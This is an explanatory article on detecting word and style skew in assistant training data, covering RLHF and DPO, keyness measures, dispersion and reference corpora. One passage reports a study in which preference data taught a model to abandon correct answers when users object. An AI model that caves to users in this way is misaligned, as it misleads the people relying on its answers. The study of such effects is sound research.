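# Detecting Word and Style Bias in Preference and Fine-Tuning Data

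## The data that shape an assistant, and how they can be skewed

Use of the word "goblin" in ChatGPT's answers rose 175% after OpenAI launched GPT-5.1 in November 2025, though users had not asked for goblins. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces the increase to a training reward that happened to favour metaphors with creatures.

To explain habits of this kind, such as the well-known overuse of "delve", investigators examine the two kinds of data used to turn a language model into an assistant. Fine-tuning examples are prompts paired with example answers, which the model learns to imitate. Preference pairs are two answers to the same prompt, with a label recording which one a person or another model judged better. Either kind can contain a word, phrase or style far more often than its makers intended. Reading examples one at a time rarely reveals this, because one odd word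 in one answer looks harmless.

### From base model to assistant

An assistant starts as a base model, a language model trained only to predict text. It can continue a page of prose, but it has no particular tendency to answer questions. Further training turns it into an instruct model, the kind people chat with.

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes a three-step recipe for turning OpenAI's base model GPT-3 into an assistant called InstructGPT. Later recipes add stages, but Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* still treats this one as the foundation.

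The recipe begins with supervised fine-tuning (SFT). Contractors wrote good answers to about 13,000 prompts, and the training raised the probability of each word in those answers, given the words before it. SFT doesn't distinguish the words that make an answer good from those its writer merely happened to use, so the model learns both.

Next comes the reward model. For about 33,000 prompts, contractors ranked between four and nine answers, and each ranking breaks down into pairs: four answers give six pairs, nine give thirty-six. From these pairs a second model learns to give any answer a single score. The usual link between scores and choices is the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952:

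P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

With equal scores, each answer wins half the time. A lead of 1 gives A about a 73% chance of winning, and a lead of 2 gives it about 88%. Training adjusts the scores to make the recorded choices as likely as possible. Only the difference between the scores enters the formula, so whatever the two answers share equally has no effect on the prediction. Lambert notes that "chosen" only means better than the alternative shown, and both answers may be wrong. The score also has to reflect many influences at once. In *Lecture 8* of the course that goes with the book, Lambert lists helpfulness, honesty, tone, format and length, along with the labeler's culture and the interface the labeler used.

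In the last step, the assistant answers about 31,000 further prompts, the reward model scores the answers, and training pushes the assistant towards higher scores. A penalty limits how far it drifts from the fine-tuned model it started as. This is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, showed how to do without the separate reward model. They worked out which assistant would be the best one for any given reward, penalty included, and then turned the equation round, so that the assistant's own probabilities imply a reward:

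reward of an answer = β × log (its probability under the new model / its probability under the starting model)

Here β sets the strength of the penalty. The full equation has one more term, but it depends only on the prompt, so it cancels in a comparison of two answers to the same prompt. Substituting this reward into the Bradley-Terry formula gives a training rule that works directly on the pairs. Each update makes the chosen answer more probable relative to the rejected one, and updates are largest where the model still ranks the pair wrongly. The method is abbreviated DPO. "Preference learning" covers both DPO and RLHF.

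Current recipes are longer. Tülu 3, an open recipe that Lambert describes, used about a million fine-tuning examples, about a million preference pairs, and then a short round of reinforcement learning on some 10,000 prompts with checkable answers. For several 2026 models, developers also trained specialist models first and then had one student learn from all of them, with feedback on each word of its own answers. The specialists' vocabulary could reach the student this way too, and the process leaves no fixed set of answers to inspect afterwards.

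### Who writes and who judges

InstructGPT's prompts came mostly from customers trying out earlier versions of the model on OpenAI's website, and partly from contractors. The contractors, about 40 in all, also wrote example answers and ranked competing answers generated by the models. Two contractors ranking the same pair of answers agreed about 73% of the time. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledged that the resulting model matched the preferences of "a specific group of people", chiefly the contractors and the researchers who instructed them.

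Other models now do much of this work, and Lambert, in *Lecture 7*, describes AI-generated text being used at every stage, from prompts to labels. It has largely replaced human writing in fine-tuning examples, but the shift is less clear for preference pairs. Lambert puts the cost of a human judgement at one to ten dollars or more and that of an AI judgement at under a cent, yet the leading laboratories still guard their human preference data as a competitive advantage. Nobody outside those laboratories knows the proportions of human and AI data used to train the latest models.

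The pipeline in *Human or Synthetic?* (Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues, 2026), which uses no human writers or labelers, gives a fair idea of how synthetic preference data are made. A small open model writes an opening prompt in the role of a randomly drawn persona, continues the conversation for up to three turns, and then answers the last turn twice. A larger model compares the two answers 32 times, in shuffled order, and the answer it chooses more often is labeled as preferred. Each example costs one or two cents, compared with an estimated $1.30 for a human one. At every matched budget up to $1,000, assistants trained on the synthetic pairs did at least as well as those trained on human pairs, though another AI judge scored them.

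On average, 92% of the labelling judge's votes on helpfulness agreed with its own majority vote. This measures only consistency, and a judge with a fixed preference for long answers would be just as consistent.

### Prompts, answers and labels

Movva, Milli and colleagues (2025), in *What’s In My Human Feedback?*, split a preference dataset into the three things that generate it:

P(prompt, answers, label) = P(prompt) × P(two answers, given the prompt) × P(label, given the prompt and the answers)

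Fine-tuning examples have the first two factors and lack the third. Skew can enter through any of them.

Prompts affect which words are common in a dataset. Over 96% of the InstructGPT data was in English, and nearly half of the customers' prompts asked the model to generate text. In PRISM, a dataset of conversations with many different models, the organisers encouraged people to raise contentious subjects such as abortion and religion. Words about those subjects will therefore be common in PRISM regardless of which model answers or who judges the answers.

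How a dataset's makers produce its answers affects how those answers differ. Annotators for two datasets, PRISM and Community Alignment, were given the same instruction to start conversations about values. But PRISM drew its answers from 21 models, while Community Alignment prompted a single model for four answers with "diverse values". Movva and colleagues found that the PRISM answers differ mainly in style, tone and whether they engage at all, while the Community Alignment answers differ mainly in what they recommend. Labels can reveal a preference only for something that varies between the answers on offer. When one model writes both answers, as in the pipeline of Banerjee and colleagues, the words it favors will tend to appear in both, so labelers can't vote against them.

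A set of answers can also be skewed in a way that no single answer shows. Nearly half of the 260,000 preference pairs for Olmo 3, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, were made without judging the answers. In these pairs, a large model, Qwen3-32B, wrote every chosen answer, and a very small one, Qwen3-0.6B, wrote every rejected answer. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (Blank, Ying and colleagues, 2026) examines how this affected one bad habit, giving up a correct answer when the user objects. The large model does this 22.5 times as often as the small one. The preference data contain no plain instance of the habit, and a user corrects a fact in only 11 examples. Yet the habit rose from 12% to 32% of test conversations during the DPO stage.

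They then trained on the pairs from the two Qwen models alone and got 35%. When they swapped the labels, so that the small model's answers counted as chosen, the rate fell to 0.6%. This reversal is the strongest part of the evidence because the texts were the same both times. However, sycophancy is a behaviour rather than a word, and the tests used multiple-choice questions. The experiment therefore shows how a verbal habit could arise, but not that any particular word has become a habit this way.

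Preference labels also vary because people in different settings want different things. On LMArena, a public site where visitors vote between two models' answers, refusing lowers an answer's predicted chance of winning by 31 percentage points, after controlling for length. In HH-RLHF, an early dataset from the AI company Anthropic, annotators prefer refusals when requests are violent or illegal. Flippant jokes help an answer on Reddit but hurt it in HH-RLHF. Lambert reports a rule of thumb from early debates that human preference data are noisy but have little bias, while AI labels have little noise but much bias. The LMArena result is hard to reconcile with the claim about human data, because a 31-point effect is not noise.

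The three sources also interact, which makes a label easy to misread. In Community Alignment, answers that stress environmental sustainability lose by 34 points. Movva and colleagues looked at the examples and attributed the losses to prompts that had nothing to do with sustainability. Indifference to the environment seems a less likely explanation, since three quarters of the annotators place themselves in the political centre or on the left. A reward model could still learn to mark down answers that discuss sustainability, even when a user asks about it.

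### Three kinds of skew in a toy dataset

A hypothetical dataset contains 100 preference pairs, one per prompt, for a total of 200 model answers. Half of the prompts are about cooking and half about income tax. For comparison, human writers have answered each prompt once. The example treats the counts as exact rates, with no random variation.

| Feature | Cooking, chosen | Cooking, rejected | Tax, chosen | Tax, rejected | All model answers | Human answers |
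|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "crucial" | 30 of 50 | 30 of 50 | 30 of 50 | 30 of 50 | 60% | 5% |
| "arguably" | 6 of 50 | 2 of 50 | 6 of 50 | 2 of 50 | 8% | 8% |
| emoji | 20 of 50 | 20 of 50 | 0 of 50 | 0 of 50 | 20% | 20% |

"Crucial" has an overall skew. It is twelve times as common in the model answers as in the human ones, and this ratio holds across subjects and in both winning and losing answers. Among pairs where only one answer has the word, that answer wins exactly half the time, so the labels don't favor it, but fine-tuning on the model answers would still teach a model to use it more often.

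"Arguably" has a chosen–rejected skew, occurring in 12 chosen answers and only 4 rejected ones. Counting words across the whole dataset doesn't reveal this, since the model and human answers use the word equally often. If it never occurs on both sides of a pair, the answer with "arguably" was chosen in 12 of 16 pairs. A reward model with no other information would give the word a bonus of about 1.1, the difference in score that corresponds to a 75% chance of being chosen under the Bradley-Terry formula. The labelers may never have noticed the word; perhaps careful answers simply contain it more often.

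Emoji have a prompt-linked skew. Their overall rate matches the human one, and they are equally common in chosen and rejected answers. But they appear only in the cooking answers, whereas we assume the human writers used them equally often in both subjects. A model that learned this pattern would use emoji in 40% of its cooking answers and none of its tax answers. If four in five users then asked about cooking, 32% of all its answers would have emoji, with no change in the model.

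In real data the three overlap, and common practice lets one affect another. Banerjee and colleagues, following Rafailov and colleagues, used the chosen answers from their preference pairs as fine-tuning examples. Doing the same with the toy data would raise the share of fine-tuning examples containing "arguably" from 8% to 12% before preference learning begins.

### Over-represented compared with what

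Each of these findings depends on a comparison. The 60% rate for "crucial" is notable only in comparison with the 5%. If the comparison were with another assistant that also writes "crucial" in 60% of its answers, there would be nothing to report. The text being examined is the target corpus, and the text it is compared with is the reference corpus. Over-representation means a higher rate in the target corpus than in the reference corpus, so a claim of over-representation is unclear unless it names the reference corpus. The goblin figure, too, is relative, in its case to ChatGPT before the launch of GPT-5.1.

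Skew is any systematic departure from the chosen comparison, good or bad. Bias is a skew that someone judges to be a fault, by a standard they can state. A reader may want emoji in a recipe but not in advice about a tax return, so frequent emoji in recipes can be a skew without being a bias.

Length is a harder case. *Olmo 3* (2025) reports that the chosen answers in preference data are often significantly longer than the rejected ones. Olmo's own data had this skew for two reasons: the AI judge tended to prefer longer answers, and in the pairs with no judge, the larger model wrote more. Because a longer answer can be better, the developers did not try to remove the difference altogether. In the chat and multi-turn portions, they dropped the pairs whose answers differed by more than 100 tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one) and left the rest of the skew in place.

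## Measuring whether a word, phrase or style is over-represented

Unlike the toy dataset, which had three features and exact rates, a real preference dataset has tens of thousands of different words, most of them rare, and any two collections of text differ somewhat by chance. Corpus linguists have worked on this problem for decades. They use the term "keyness" for how strongly a word distinguishes one corpus from another, but they have no single formula for it. *Evaluation of keyness metrics* (Sönning, 2023) compares 32 metrics, and the choice among them can determine whether "the" or a very obscure word ranks first.

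### From raw text to rates

Investigators first clean the data by removing duplicate documents, leftover markup and anything else that isn't part of the language they want to compare. *Isolating LLM Lexical Bias* (Ming, Hernandez and Juzek, 2026) compared the second halves of 42,000 scientific abstracts with continuations that models wrote from the first halves. Fixed rules tidied the spacing and removed any text after the end of an abstract. A small language model, GPT-4o-mini, then deleted openers such as "Certainly, here is", repeated loops and remarks to the user, with instructions never to rephrase. The human abstracts went through the same two steps, because cleaning only one side would itself create differences. Ming and colleagues acknowledge that the cleaning model may still leave subtle traces.

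Cleaning can also remove the words or formatting being measured. Someone who suspects that a dataset teaches assistants to begin with "Certainly", or to use bullets and bold type, has to count these before cleaning.

Next, software reduces each word to its lemma, or dictionary form, so that "delves", "delved" and "delving" all count towards "delve". Otherwise the skew is split between several forms, each of which may look unremarkable. The software also tags each word's part of speech, which separates the verb "highlight" from the noun. Lemmas can still be too narrow. In *Problematising characteristicness*, Prentice, Knight and colleagues (2021) point out that saying a gene is "associated with" a trait means the same as saying it has an "association" with it. They grouped such words into families by hand, with an expert's help. Family counts can hide a model's overuse of one fixed form, so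 it helps to keep the original forms too.

Many scripts also discard function words such as "the" and "her". Monroe, Colaresi and Quinn (2008), in *Fightin' Words*, argue against this. They compared what Democratic and Republican senators said about abortion, a debate in which "her" has political content. Function words are also worth keeping when analyzing model text, because "to", "these" and "this" rank near the top of the items that Ming and colleagues found instruct models overusing. The comma ranks twelfth.

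What remains is to count and to normalise, usually to a rate per million words:

rate = uses of the word / total words × 1,000,000

Raw counts are misleading whenever one corpus is larger than the other. In the Senate data, raw counts make "the", "of" and "and" look like distinctively Republican words because Republicans spoke more on the subject.

### Comparing the rates

Suppose a word occurs *a* times among the N₁ words of the target corpus and *b* times among the N₂ words of the reference corpus. The plainest comparisons divide one rate by the other, or subtract:

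rate ratio = (a / N₁) / (b / N₂)

rate difference = a / N₁ − b / N₂

The log-likelihood statistic, G², and chi-square, χ², start instead from the counts one would expect if the word had the same rate in both corpora:

E₁ = N₁ × (a + b) / (N₁ + N₂)

E₂ = N₂ × (a + b) / (N₁ + N₂)

G² = 2 × [a × ln(a / E₁) + b × ln(b / E₂)]

χ² = (a − E₁)² / E₁ + (b − E₂)² / E₂

Both statistics are zero when the observed counts match the expected counts, and they grow as the counts move further apart. These are the two-cell forms. The four-cell forms add matching terms for all the other words in each corpus, which changes the values little unless the word is very common. If the word's true rate were the same in both corpora and words were drawn independently, either statistic would exceed 6.63 only about 1% of the time.

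Monroe and colleagues recommend a measure that takes account of both the size of a difference and the uncertainty about it. In effect they add a batch of imaginary text to each corpus before comparing. The batch has α₀ words, and α of them are the word in question, in the proportion one would expect from ordinary text of that kind:

δ = ln[(a + α) / (N₁ + α₀ − a − α)] − ln[(b + α) / (N₂ + α₀ − b − α)]

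variance of δ ≈ 1 / (a + α) + 1 / (b + α)

z = δ / √variance

Here δ is the log-odds ratio, and the imaginary text is a Dirichlet prior. The prior pulls every word's δ towards "no difference", more strongly when the real corpora are small, and prevents a count of zero from producing an infinite ratio. The variance is large for rare words, so they need a big difference to get a high z.

The measures give different results for three words in two corpora of 2 million words each. Word A appears 10 times in the reference corpus and 250 times in the target corpus, word B appears 1 and 20 times, and word C appears 20,000 and 24,000 times. The z-scores use a prior of 100,000 imaginary words, distributed in the same proportions as the words in the two corpora combined. For the last two rows, each corpus consists of 10,000 documents of 200 words. Uses of A and C are spread randomly across the documents,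 but all 20 uses of B in the target corpus are in one document.

| Measure | Word A | Word B | Word C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uses, reference → target | 10 → 250 | 1 → 20 | 20,000 → 24,000 |
| Rate per million | 5 → 125 | 0.5 → 10 | 10,000 → 12,000 |
| Rate ratio | 25 | 20 | 1.2 |
| Rate difference per million | 120 | 9.5 | 2,000 |
| G² (two-cell) | 276 | 21 | 364 |
| χ² (two-cell) | 222 | 17 | 364 |
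| z of the log-odds ratio | 10.8 | 3.1 | 18.8 |
| Share of documents with the word | 0.1% → 2.5% | 0.01% → 0.01% | 86% → 91% |
| Ratio of windowed prevalence | 21 | 2 | 1.15 |

A and B have nearly the same ratio and C's is much lower, but C ranks first by rate difference, G², χ² or z. Someone looking for a verbal tic like "delve" would want A at the top. C behaves like an ordinary function word, and few readers would notice a 20% rise in it, though that rise adds 4,000 uses across the corpus. B could be the name of a character in one story, which none of the measures above the last two rows would show.

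### Size of effect and statistical significance

C's high G² has a simple explanation. Write p for the share of a word's uses that fall in the target corpus, and s for the target corpus's share of all the text. The two-cell formula then rearranges to

G² = 2 × (a + b) × [p × ln(p / s) + (1 − p) × ln((1 − p) / (1 − s))]

The part in square brackets depends only on how unevenly the word is split between the corpora, and is 0.53 for A, 0.50 for B and 0.004 for C. The part in front is twice the number of uses, 520 for A and 88,000 for C, which is enough to put C ahead. G² therefore depends on both the size of a difference and the amount of data. The part in brackets is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which *CLLT 'versus' Corpora and IJCL* (Wulff and Gries, 2024) uses by itself as a keyness measure because it depends much less on how common a word is.

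In real corpora, ranking words by G² can give very different results from ranking them by percentage difference in rate. Gabrielatos and Marchi (2011), in *Keyness*, compared British broadsheet newspapers from 1993 and 2005, about 250 million words in all. "The" had the second-highest G² of any word, 32,366, though its rate differed by only 9.7%. "Serb" and "British" had almost the same G², but the rate of "Serb" differed by about 1,500% and that of "British" by 47%. The top 100 words by G² and the top 100 by percentage difference had only three words in common. Gabrielatos and Marchi conclude that keywords should be ranked by the size of the difference, using significance only to filter out differences that could be chance.

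Ratios have the opposite weakness of favouring obscure words. In the Senate speeches, Republicans' odds of using a variant of "baby", a word relevant to the abortion debate, were 5.4 times those of Democrats, but for "April" the figure was 7.4. Monroe and colleagues found that z-scores brought out words a student of the debate would recognise, though some function words still ranked too high. When they added a prior based on Senate speech across all topics, words such as "infant" and "brutal" replaced "the", "you", "not", "of" and "be" in the Republican top twenty.

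Their standard was whether the words made sense to people who know the debate, which is reasonable but informal. The prior has less effect in the three-word example. It cuts A's ratio from 25 to about 15.5 and B's from 20 to about 13.5, and C still has the highest z. A list ranked by z therefore also needs a minimum effect size, such as a rate at least twice that of the reference corpus.

Pojanapunya and Watson Todd (2018), in *Log-likelihood and odds ratio*, analysed fraud emails and research articles and found that log-likelihood highlights fairly common words that serve the genre, while the odds ratio highlights specialised ones. This suggests using both measures on training data. A small relative rise in "these" could change how every answer reads, while a 25-fold rise in a rare word affects few answers but is the sort of thing users complain about.

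### Testing thousands of words at once

A 1% significance threshold is strict for testing one word but produces many false positives across a whole vocabulary. Even if two corpora came from the same source, testing 20,000 lemmas at that threshold would flag about 200 of them.

The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the threshold by the number of tests. Here, it accepts a word only if p is below 0.0000005, or G² is above about 25. It guards against even one false alarm but misses many real differences. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure is more lenient. It sorts the words by p-value, smallest first, finds the last word whose p-value is no larger than its rank × 0.01 / 20,000, and accepts that word and all those before it. Under its assumptions, no more than about 1% of the accepted words will be false alarms on average.

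Word B has a G² of 21 and a p-value of about 0.000004. It narrowly fails the Bonferroni threshold, but passes Benjamini–Hochberg if at least eight other words have smaller p-values. If B had appeared 40 times in the same document, G² would be 47 and B would pass both, but the evidence would be no better because it would still come from one document. Corrections for multiple testing cannot fix these incorrect p-values, because they assume that each p-value is valid.

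The log-likelihood test overstates significance because it treats each word in a corpus as an independent draw, whereas a document that uses a name once will probably use it again. Sönning illustrates this with ten target texts and ten reference texts of 2,000 words each. The target texts contain a word 0, 0, 4, 6, 6, 10, 18, 20, 30 and 36 times; the reference texts contain it 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 2, 2, 2, 6 and 10 times. The log-likelihood test gives a p-value below one in a quadrillion, which is absurd for twenty texts. The Wilcoxon rank-sum test, which ranks the texts by how often each uses the word, gives 0.022. A test that considers only whether each text contains the word gives 0.155.

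Investigators can check any of these tests on their own data by pooling the documents from both corpora, splitting them at random into two groups, and running the comparison again. Since the groups now differ only by chance, a sound test should flag about 1% of words at the 1% threshold. Sönning reports that in studies of this kind, tests that treat each text as the unit outperform those that treat each word as the unit. For preference data, the unit may have to be larger than a single text. Two answers to the same prompt share a subject, so the random split should keep them together.

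### How evenly a word is spread

Dispersion is how evenly a word is spread over the documents of a corpus. The simplest measure is the share of documents that contain the word. For B, the share is 0.01% in both corpora, so the apparent twentyfold increase disappears. For A, the share rises from 0.1% to about 2.5%.

Finer measures also account for how often each document uses the word. Gries's DP takes the absolute difference between each document's share of the text and its share of the word's uses, sums these differences, and halves the total. Zero means a perfectly even spread, and values near 1 mean that a few documents contain nearly all the uses. The result is 0.40 for Sönning's ten target texts and 0.53 for the reference texts. DP is less helpful for rare words in short documents. Because 250 uses can appear in at most 250 of 10,000 documents, A has a DP of about 0.98 even though it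 is spread as widely as possible. A simpler measure is the average number of uses per document that contains the word, which is about 1 for A and 20 for B.

The share of documents containing a word depends on document length, which matters a good deal for preference data. A word used at random, on average once per thousand words, will appear in about 18% of 200-word answers and 33% of 400-word ones. Olmo 3 reports that chosen answers are often longer than rejected ones, so words would appear in more of the chosen answers even if labelers had no preference for them.

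Ming and colleagues deal with length and repetition together, using a measure they call windowed document prevalence. From each document they take four stretches, or windows, of 50 tokens, at the same relative positions in the human and the model-written versions. A window scores 1 if the word occurs in it at all and 0 if it doesn't, and the document's score is the average of its four windows. With R documents, whose scores add up to c, the prevalence is

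(c + ½) / (R + 1)

Adding the extra half is called Jeffreys smoothing. It gives a word that never occurs in 10,000 documents a prevalence of 0.00005 instead of zero, so ratios that divide by it stay finite. It has almost no effect on common words.

In the three-word example, suppose the four windows exactly cover each 200-word document. B's target document adds at most 1 to c, however often it repeats the word, and the one reference use adds 0.25. After smoothing, B's ratio is 1.5 / 0.75, or 2, compared with 20 from the raw rates. A's ratio drops only from 25 to 21 because its uses are in separate documents.

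Ming and colleagues' ranking hardly changed when they used windows of 40 or 60 tokens or moved the windows at random. In comparing human, base-model and instruct-model text, they rank words by differences in prevalence rather than ratios, which helps explain why "to" comes first on their list. They also leave out a text if any version of it is too short to fill a window. This matters little for abstracts, where they forced the models to write at least 120 tokens. In chat data it would remove the shortest answers, which may well have a style of their own.

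### What comparative studies recommend

Sönning tested how well the 32 measures identify verbs typical of academic writing. The target corpus was research articles, and the reference corpus was fiction. The answer key was a published list of academic words, which included 223 verbs common enough to use. He divided the texts into 100 small corpora of about 520 texts each and had every measure rank 700 verbs in each one. Coverage is the share of the 223 listed verbs that a measure placed in its top 223. Reliability, from 0 to 1, indicates how similar each measure's 100 rankings were.

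| Measure | Coverage | Reliability |
|---|---|---|
| Wilcoxon test, or probability of superiority | 0.75 | 0.93 |
| Difference in share of texts with the word | 0.75 | 0.92 |
| Log-likelihood (G²) | 0.48 | 0.81 |

The probability of superiority is the chance that a randomly chosen target text uses the word at a higher rate than a randomly chosen reference text, with ties counting half. It ranks words the same way the Wilcoxon test does but is easier to interpret. Log-likelihood did poorly, though about 80% of the 47 published keyness studies Sönning surveyed use it.

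He was surprised that differences worked better than ratios, both for rates and for shares of texts. He suspects that this is partly an artefact of the answer key, whose makers selected for common, widespread words, because only fairly common words can show a large difference. He was also surprised that rates for the whole corpus worked better than averages of each text's own rate, perhaps because the averages give short texts, whose rates are erratic, as much weight as long ones.

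Linguists disagree about the crude share-of-texts measure. Wulff and Gries object that it ignores how long a text is and how many uses it contains, and that across six corpora it follows frequency so closely that it adds little new information. Sönning found it the most reliable of the dispersion measures, and thinks its coarseness may be an advantage because small disturbances don't affect it. The measure is good enough to expose a case like B, but it can't replace measuring frequency separately.

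The ranking can't be assumed to hold for chat data, because Sönning's articles averaged about 5,000 words and he warns that shorter texts need their own study. The three-word example shows one way it could fail. With 200-word documents, A is absent from almost every text in both corpora, so most comparisons are ties at zero. Its probability of superiority is 0.51, against 0.57 for C, even though A's rate rose 25-fold. For short answers, it seems safer to rank by rate ratio or windowed prevalence, require a minimum number of documents, and use a document-based test as a filter.

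Even the best list of key items shows only which words occur at different rates. Deciding whether a word matters still requires reading examples of it in context. Prentice and colleagues drew up key items for three branches of biomedical research, keeping only terms that occurred in at least three texts, and asked experts in those branches to rate them. The experts rated fewer than half as highly characteristic and had trouble agreeing with one another.

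### Phrases, grammar and layout

Habits of style often span several words. The simplest multi-word unit to count is the n-gram, a run of n consecutive words. *Literary Non-Style in LLM-Generated Text* (2026) reports that "one of the most" occurred 2,787 times in a corpus of model text and 870 times in a human one. These are raw counts, so the model text used the phrase at 3.2 times the human rate only if the two corpora are equally long.

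N-grams catch set phrases whose individual words are too ordinary to stand out, but they miss the same phrase with one word changed. They are also harder to analyze statistically, because there are far more distinct four-word sequences than distinct words, and most of them are very rare. The sequences also overlap, so a single overused phrase such as "one of the most important" shows up as several apparent findings.

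In *Detection and Measurement of Syntactic Templates in Generated Text* (2024), Shaib, Elazar and colleagues detect sentence patterns regardless of wording by replacing every word with its part of speech and looking for repeated sequences. "A romantic comedy about a corporate executive" and "a humorous insight into the perceived class" share only the word "a", but both follow the sequence determiner, adjective, noun, preposition, determiner, adjective, noun. A template is a sequence of four to eight part-of-speech tags that is among the 100 most frequent in a corpus.

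In Shaib and colleagues' comparison of film-review summaries, an average of 95% of the models' summaries contained a six-tag template, compared with 38% of the human ones. Longer texts have more room for templates, which could explain some of the gap, so the researchers also counted templates per word. All nine models still had higher rates than the human summaries (0.040), but the difference was slight for OLMo-7B and GPT-4o (both 0.041). Llama-3-70B's rate was 0.151.

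Whether models use templates more than humans do depends on the kind of text. In medical reviews, 83% of the human texts contained a template, because the genre is formulaic, and seven of the nine models used fewer templates per word than the human writers.

Shaib and colleagues took each model's templates from that model's own output, so the rates measure how repetitive the model is, not which patterns it overuses relative to people. Measuring overuse would require counting the same template in the model's text and in human text, then comparing the rates as for a word. Templates also don't record which adjective fills a slot, so a model that always writes "crucial" looks the same as one that varies its adjectives. Mistakes by the tagging software lead to mistakes in the templates, and Shaib and colleagues tested the method only on English.

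Style can also be measured more broadly, by counting grammatical features. The linguist Douglas Biber listed features that vary between registers, such as first-person pronouns, contractions and nominalisations (nouns made from verbs or adjectives, like "implementation"). Reinhart and colleagues counted 66 of them in human texts and in continuations by six models. According to the summary in *Attribution Quality in AI-Generated Content* (2025), instruct models used nominalisations 1.5 to two times as often as people, and present participial clauses two to five times as often. The second half of "She closed the door, leaving the key inside" is a present participial clause. A classifier using only these features identified which of the seven sources (people or one of the six models) had written a text 66% of the time, compared with 14% for random guessing.

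These counts reveal a heavy, noun-laden style that can't be seen in any single word, but they don't distinguish good uses of a construction from tiresome ones. Shares of parts of speech need extra care because they must add up to 100%, so when one falls, others must rise. *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026) found 50% fewer pronouns in essays written with language models than in people's own essays, along with 14% more nouns and 33% more adjectives. Some of the rise in nouns and adjectives is bound to follow from the fall in pronouns.

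Rhetorical habits, such as denying one thing in order to assert another, are harder to count than grammatical features. A search for "not just … but" will find many examples, but it will also match sentences that don't use the device and miss cases that span two sentences. Someone has to read a sample of the matches to estimate how many are genuine, and a sample of the remaining text to estimate how many the search missed. If the search is more accurate on one corpus than on the other, the comparison will be skewed.

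Formatting marks such as headings, bold type, bullets, dashes and emoji are easy to count in the raw text, but many cleaning scripts delete them. In *What Are LLMs Doing to Scientific Communication?* (2026), punctuation was among the features that best separated original scientific writing from a model's paraphrase of it. Both the number of marks per thousand words and the share of answers with at least one mark are useful, because a single list can add twenty bullets to the count. Neither measure shows whether a list suited the content, so, as with the emoji in the toy dataset, the comparison has to be between answers to similar prompts.

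A difference in any of these features may look large in percentage terms but be no bigger than the ordinary variation within human writing. *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts* (2025) offers a sensible way to judge whether a difference is large enough to matter. It scores passages on Biber's stylistic dimensions, which are groups of features that tend to occur together, and measures how far a model's continuation lies from the human one. It then divides the average difference by the standard error of the differences between two consecutive passages of human text.

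## How the reference corpus changes what is found

Every measure of over-representation compares two corpora, so the key words found in a target corpus depend on the reference corpus. The linguist Mike Scott illustrates this with an apple in *thinking about keyness*, a page of the manual for his keyword program, WordSmith. Compared with other apples, it may stand out as rather sweet, but not as round or thin-skinned, since the others are too. Its roundness and thin skin do stand out among bananas and pineapples. Compared with cars, carpets and elephants, its most striking feature is that one can bite into it.

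What stands out in an assistant's answers depends on the reference corpus. Comparing them with other assistants' answers shows the quirks of that one model. Comparing them with people's answers to the same prompts shows what assistants have in common, and comparing them with a general sample of the web shows what answers have in common, whoever writes them.

### Five references for one target corpus

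*The Influence of the Benchmark Corpus on Keyword Analysis* (Pojanapunya and Watson Todd, 2021) reviews an experiment by Geluso and Hirch (2019), who compared each of two very similar collections of applied linguistics research with three references: a much larger body of research in the same field, newspaper and magazine articles, and fiction. The reference from the same field brought out content peculiar to each collection, such as technical terms and researchers' names. News and fiction brought out the broad concerns of applied linguistics and the style of academic writing.

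Pojanapunya and Watson Todd then ran a larger test. They compared a target corpus of 400 applied linguistics research articles, totaling 2.8 million words, with five references. One was a second set of applied linguistics articles that they collected in the same way. The most general was the British National Corpus (BNC), 100 million words of general English. They ranked words by log-likelihood (G²) and ignored any word that appeared fewer than 200 times or in fewer than 40 of the articles.

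| Reference corpus | Examples of keywords | Keywords with G² above 38.4 | Keywords found in at least half the articles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applied linguistics (near-twin) | chat, stance, anxiety | 68 | 24% |
| Social sciences and humanities | language, learners, writing | 599 | 61% |
| Science and engineering | students, they, she | 815 | 72% |
| Academic speech | of, the, by | 1,177 | 94% |
| BNC | students, proficiency, study | 1,035 | 72% |

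The examples and the last column come from shorter lists, which contain only the words in the top 5% of the range of G² values.

Only three words appeared in the top 100 of all five lists. Most of the disagreement comes from the near-twin, since the published counts imply that the other four lists shared 40 words.

Geluso and Hirch's findings suggested that a comparison with science articles would highlight the general concerns of applied linguistics, but the most distinctive keywords were personal pronouns, which Pojanapunya and Watson Todd class as style. A simpler explanation may be that applied linguists study people and engineers mostly don't, so the pronouns reflect a difference in subject rather than style. The comparison with the BNC produced no distinctive type of keyword. Pojanapunya and Watson Todd consider this an advantage because it makes the comparison the most neutral way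 to characterise a register, but they acknowledge that they tested only one target corpus.

Scott is less concerned about the choice of reference corpus. His manual says the choice generally makes little difference when the significance threshold is strict, such as p below 0.000001. In 2006 he looked for a bad reference corpus and had trouble finding one. Random samples of the BNC gave much the same keywords whatever their size, and even the works of Shakespeare gave reasonable keywords for a conversation between a doctor and a patient. But when he compared a profile of a book with nine genres from the BNC, agreement between the resulting keyword lists ranged from 20% to 70%.

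The table above can be used to test the advice about thresholds. A p-value of 0.000001 corresponds to a G² of about 24. The table's threshold of 38.4 is far stricter, with a p-value of about six in ten billion, yet the number of keywords still ranges from 68 to 1,177 depending on the reference corpus. Raising the threshold to 384 leaves no keywords for the near-twin and 378 for the BNC. A strict threshold doesn't remove the effect of register because it filters out chance differences, and register differences are systematic. Scott's view holds up best for subject words. Almost any large reference corpus will show that these articles are about language and students, and the 40 shared words look like a core of that kind. Someone auditing an assistant for verbal habits is mostly looking for style words, and a reference corpus from a different register can move those to the top of the list or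 off it.

The near-twin also serves as a control, like the random splits described earlier. At the ordinary 5% significance level, 406 words counted as over-represented in one set of articles relative to the other, although the two sets differ only in which articles they happen to contain. An investigator can discount differences of that size in the main comparison.

### Human answers and general human text

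For assistant data, the closest-matching reference corpus is a set of human answers to the same prompts. Because both sets cover the same subjects, words about recipes or tax returns largely cancel out, and the remaining differences are closer to differences in how people and models write.

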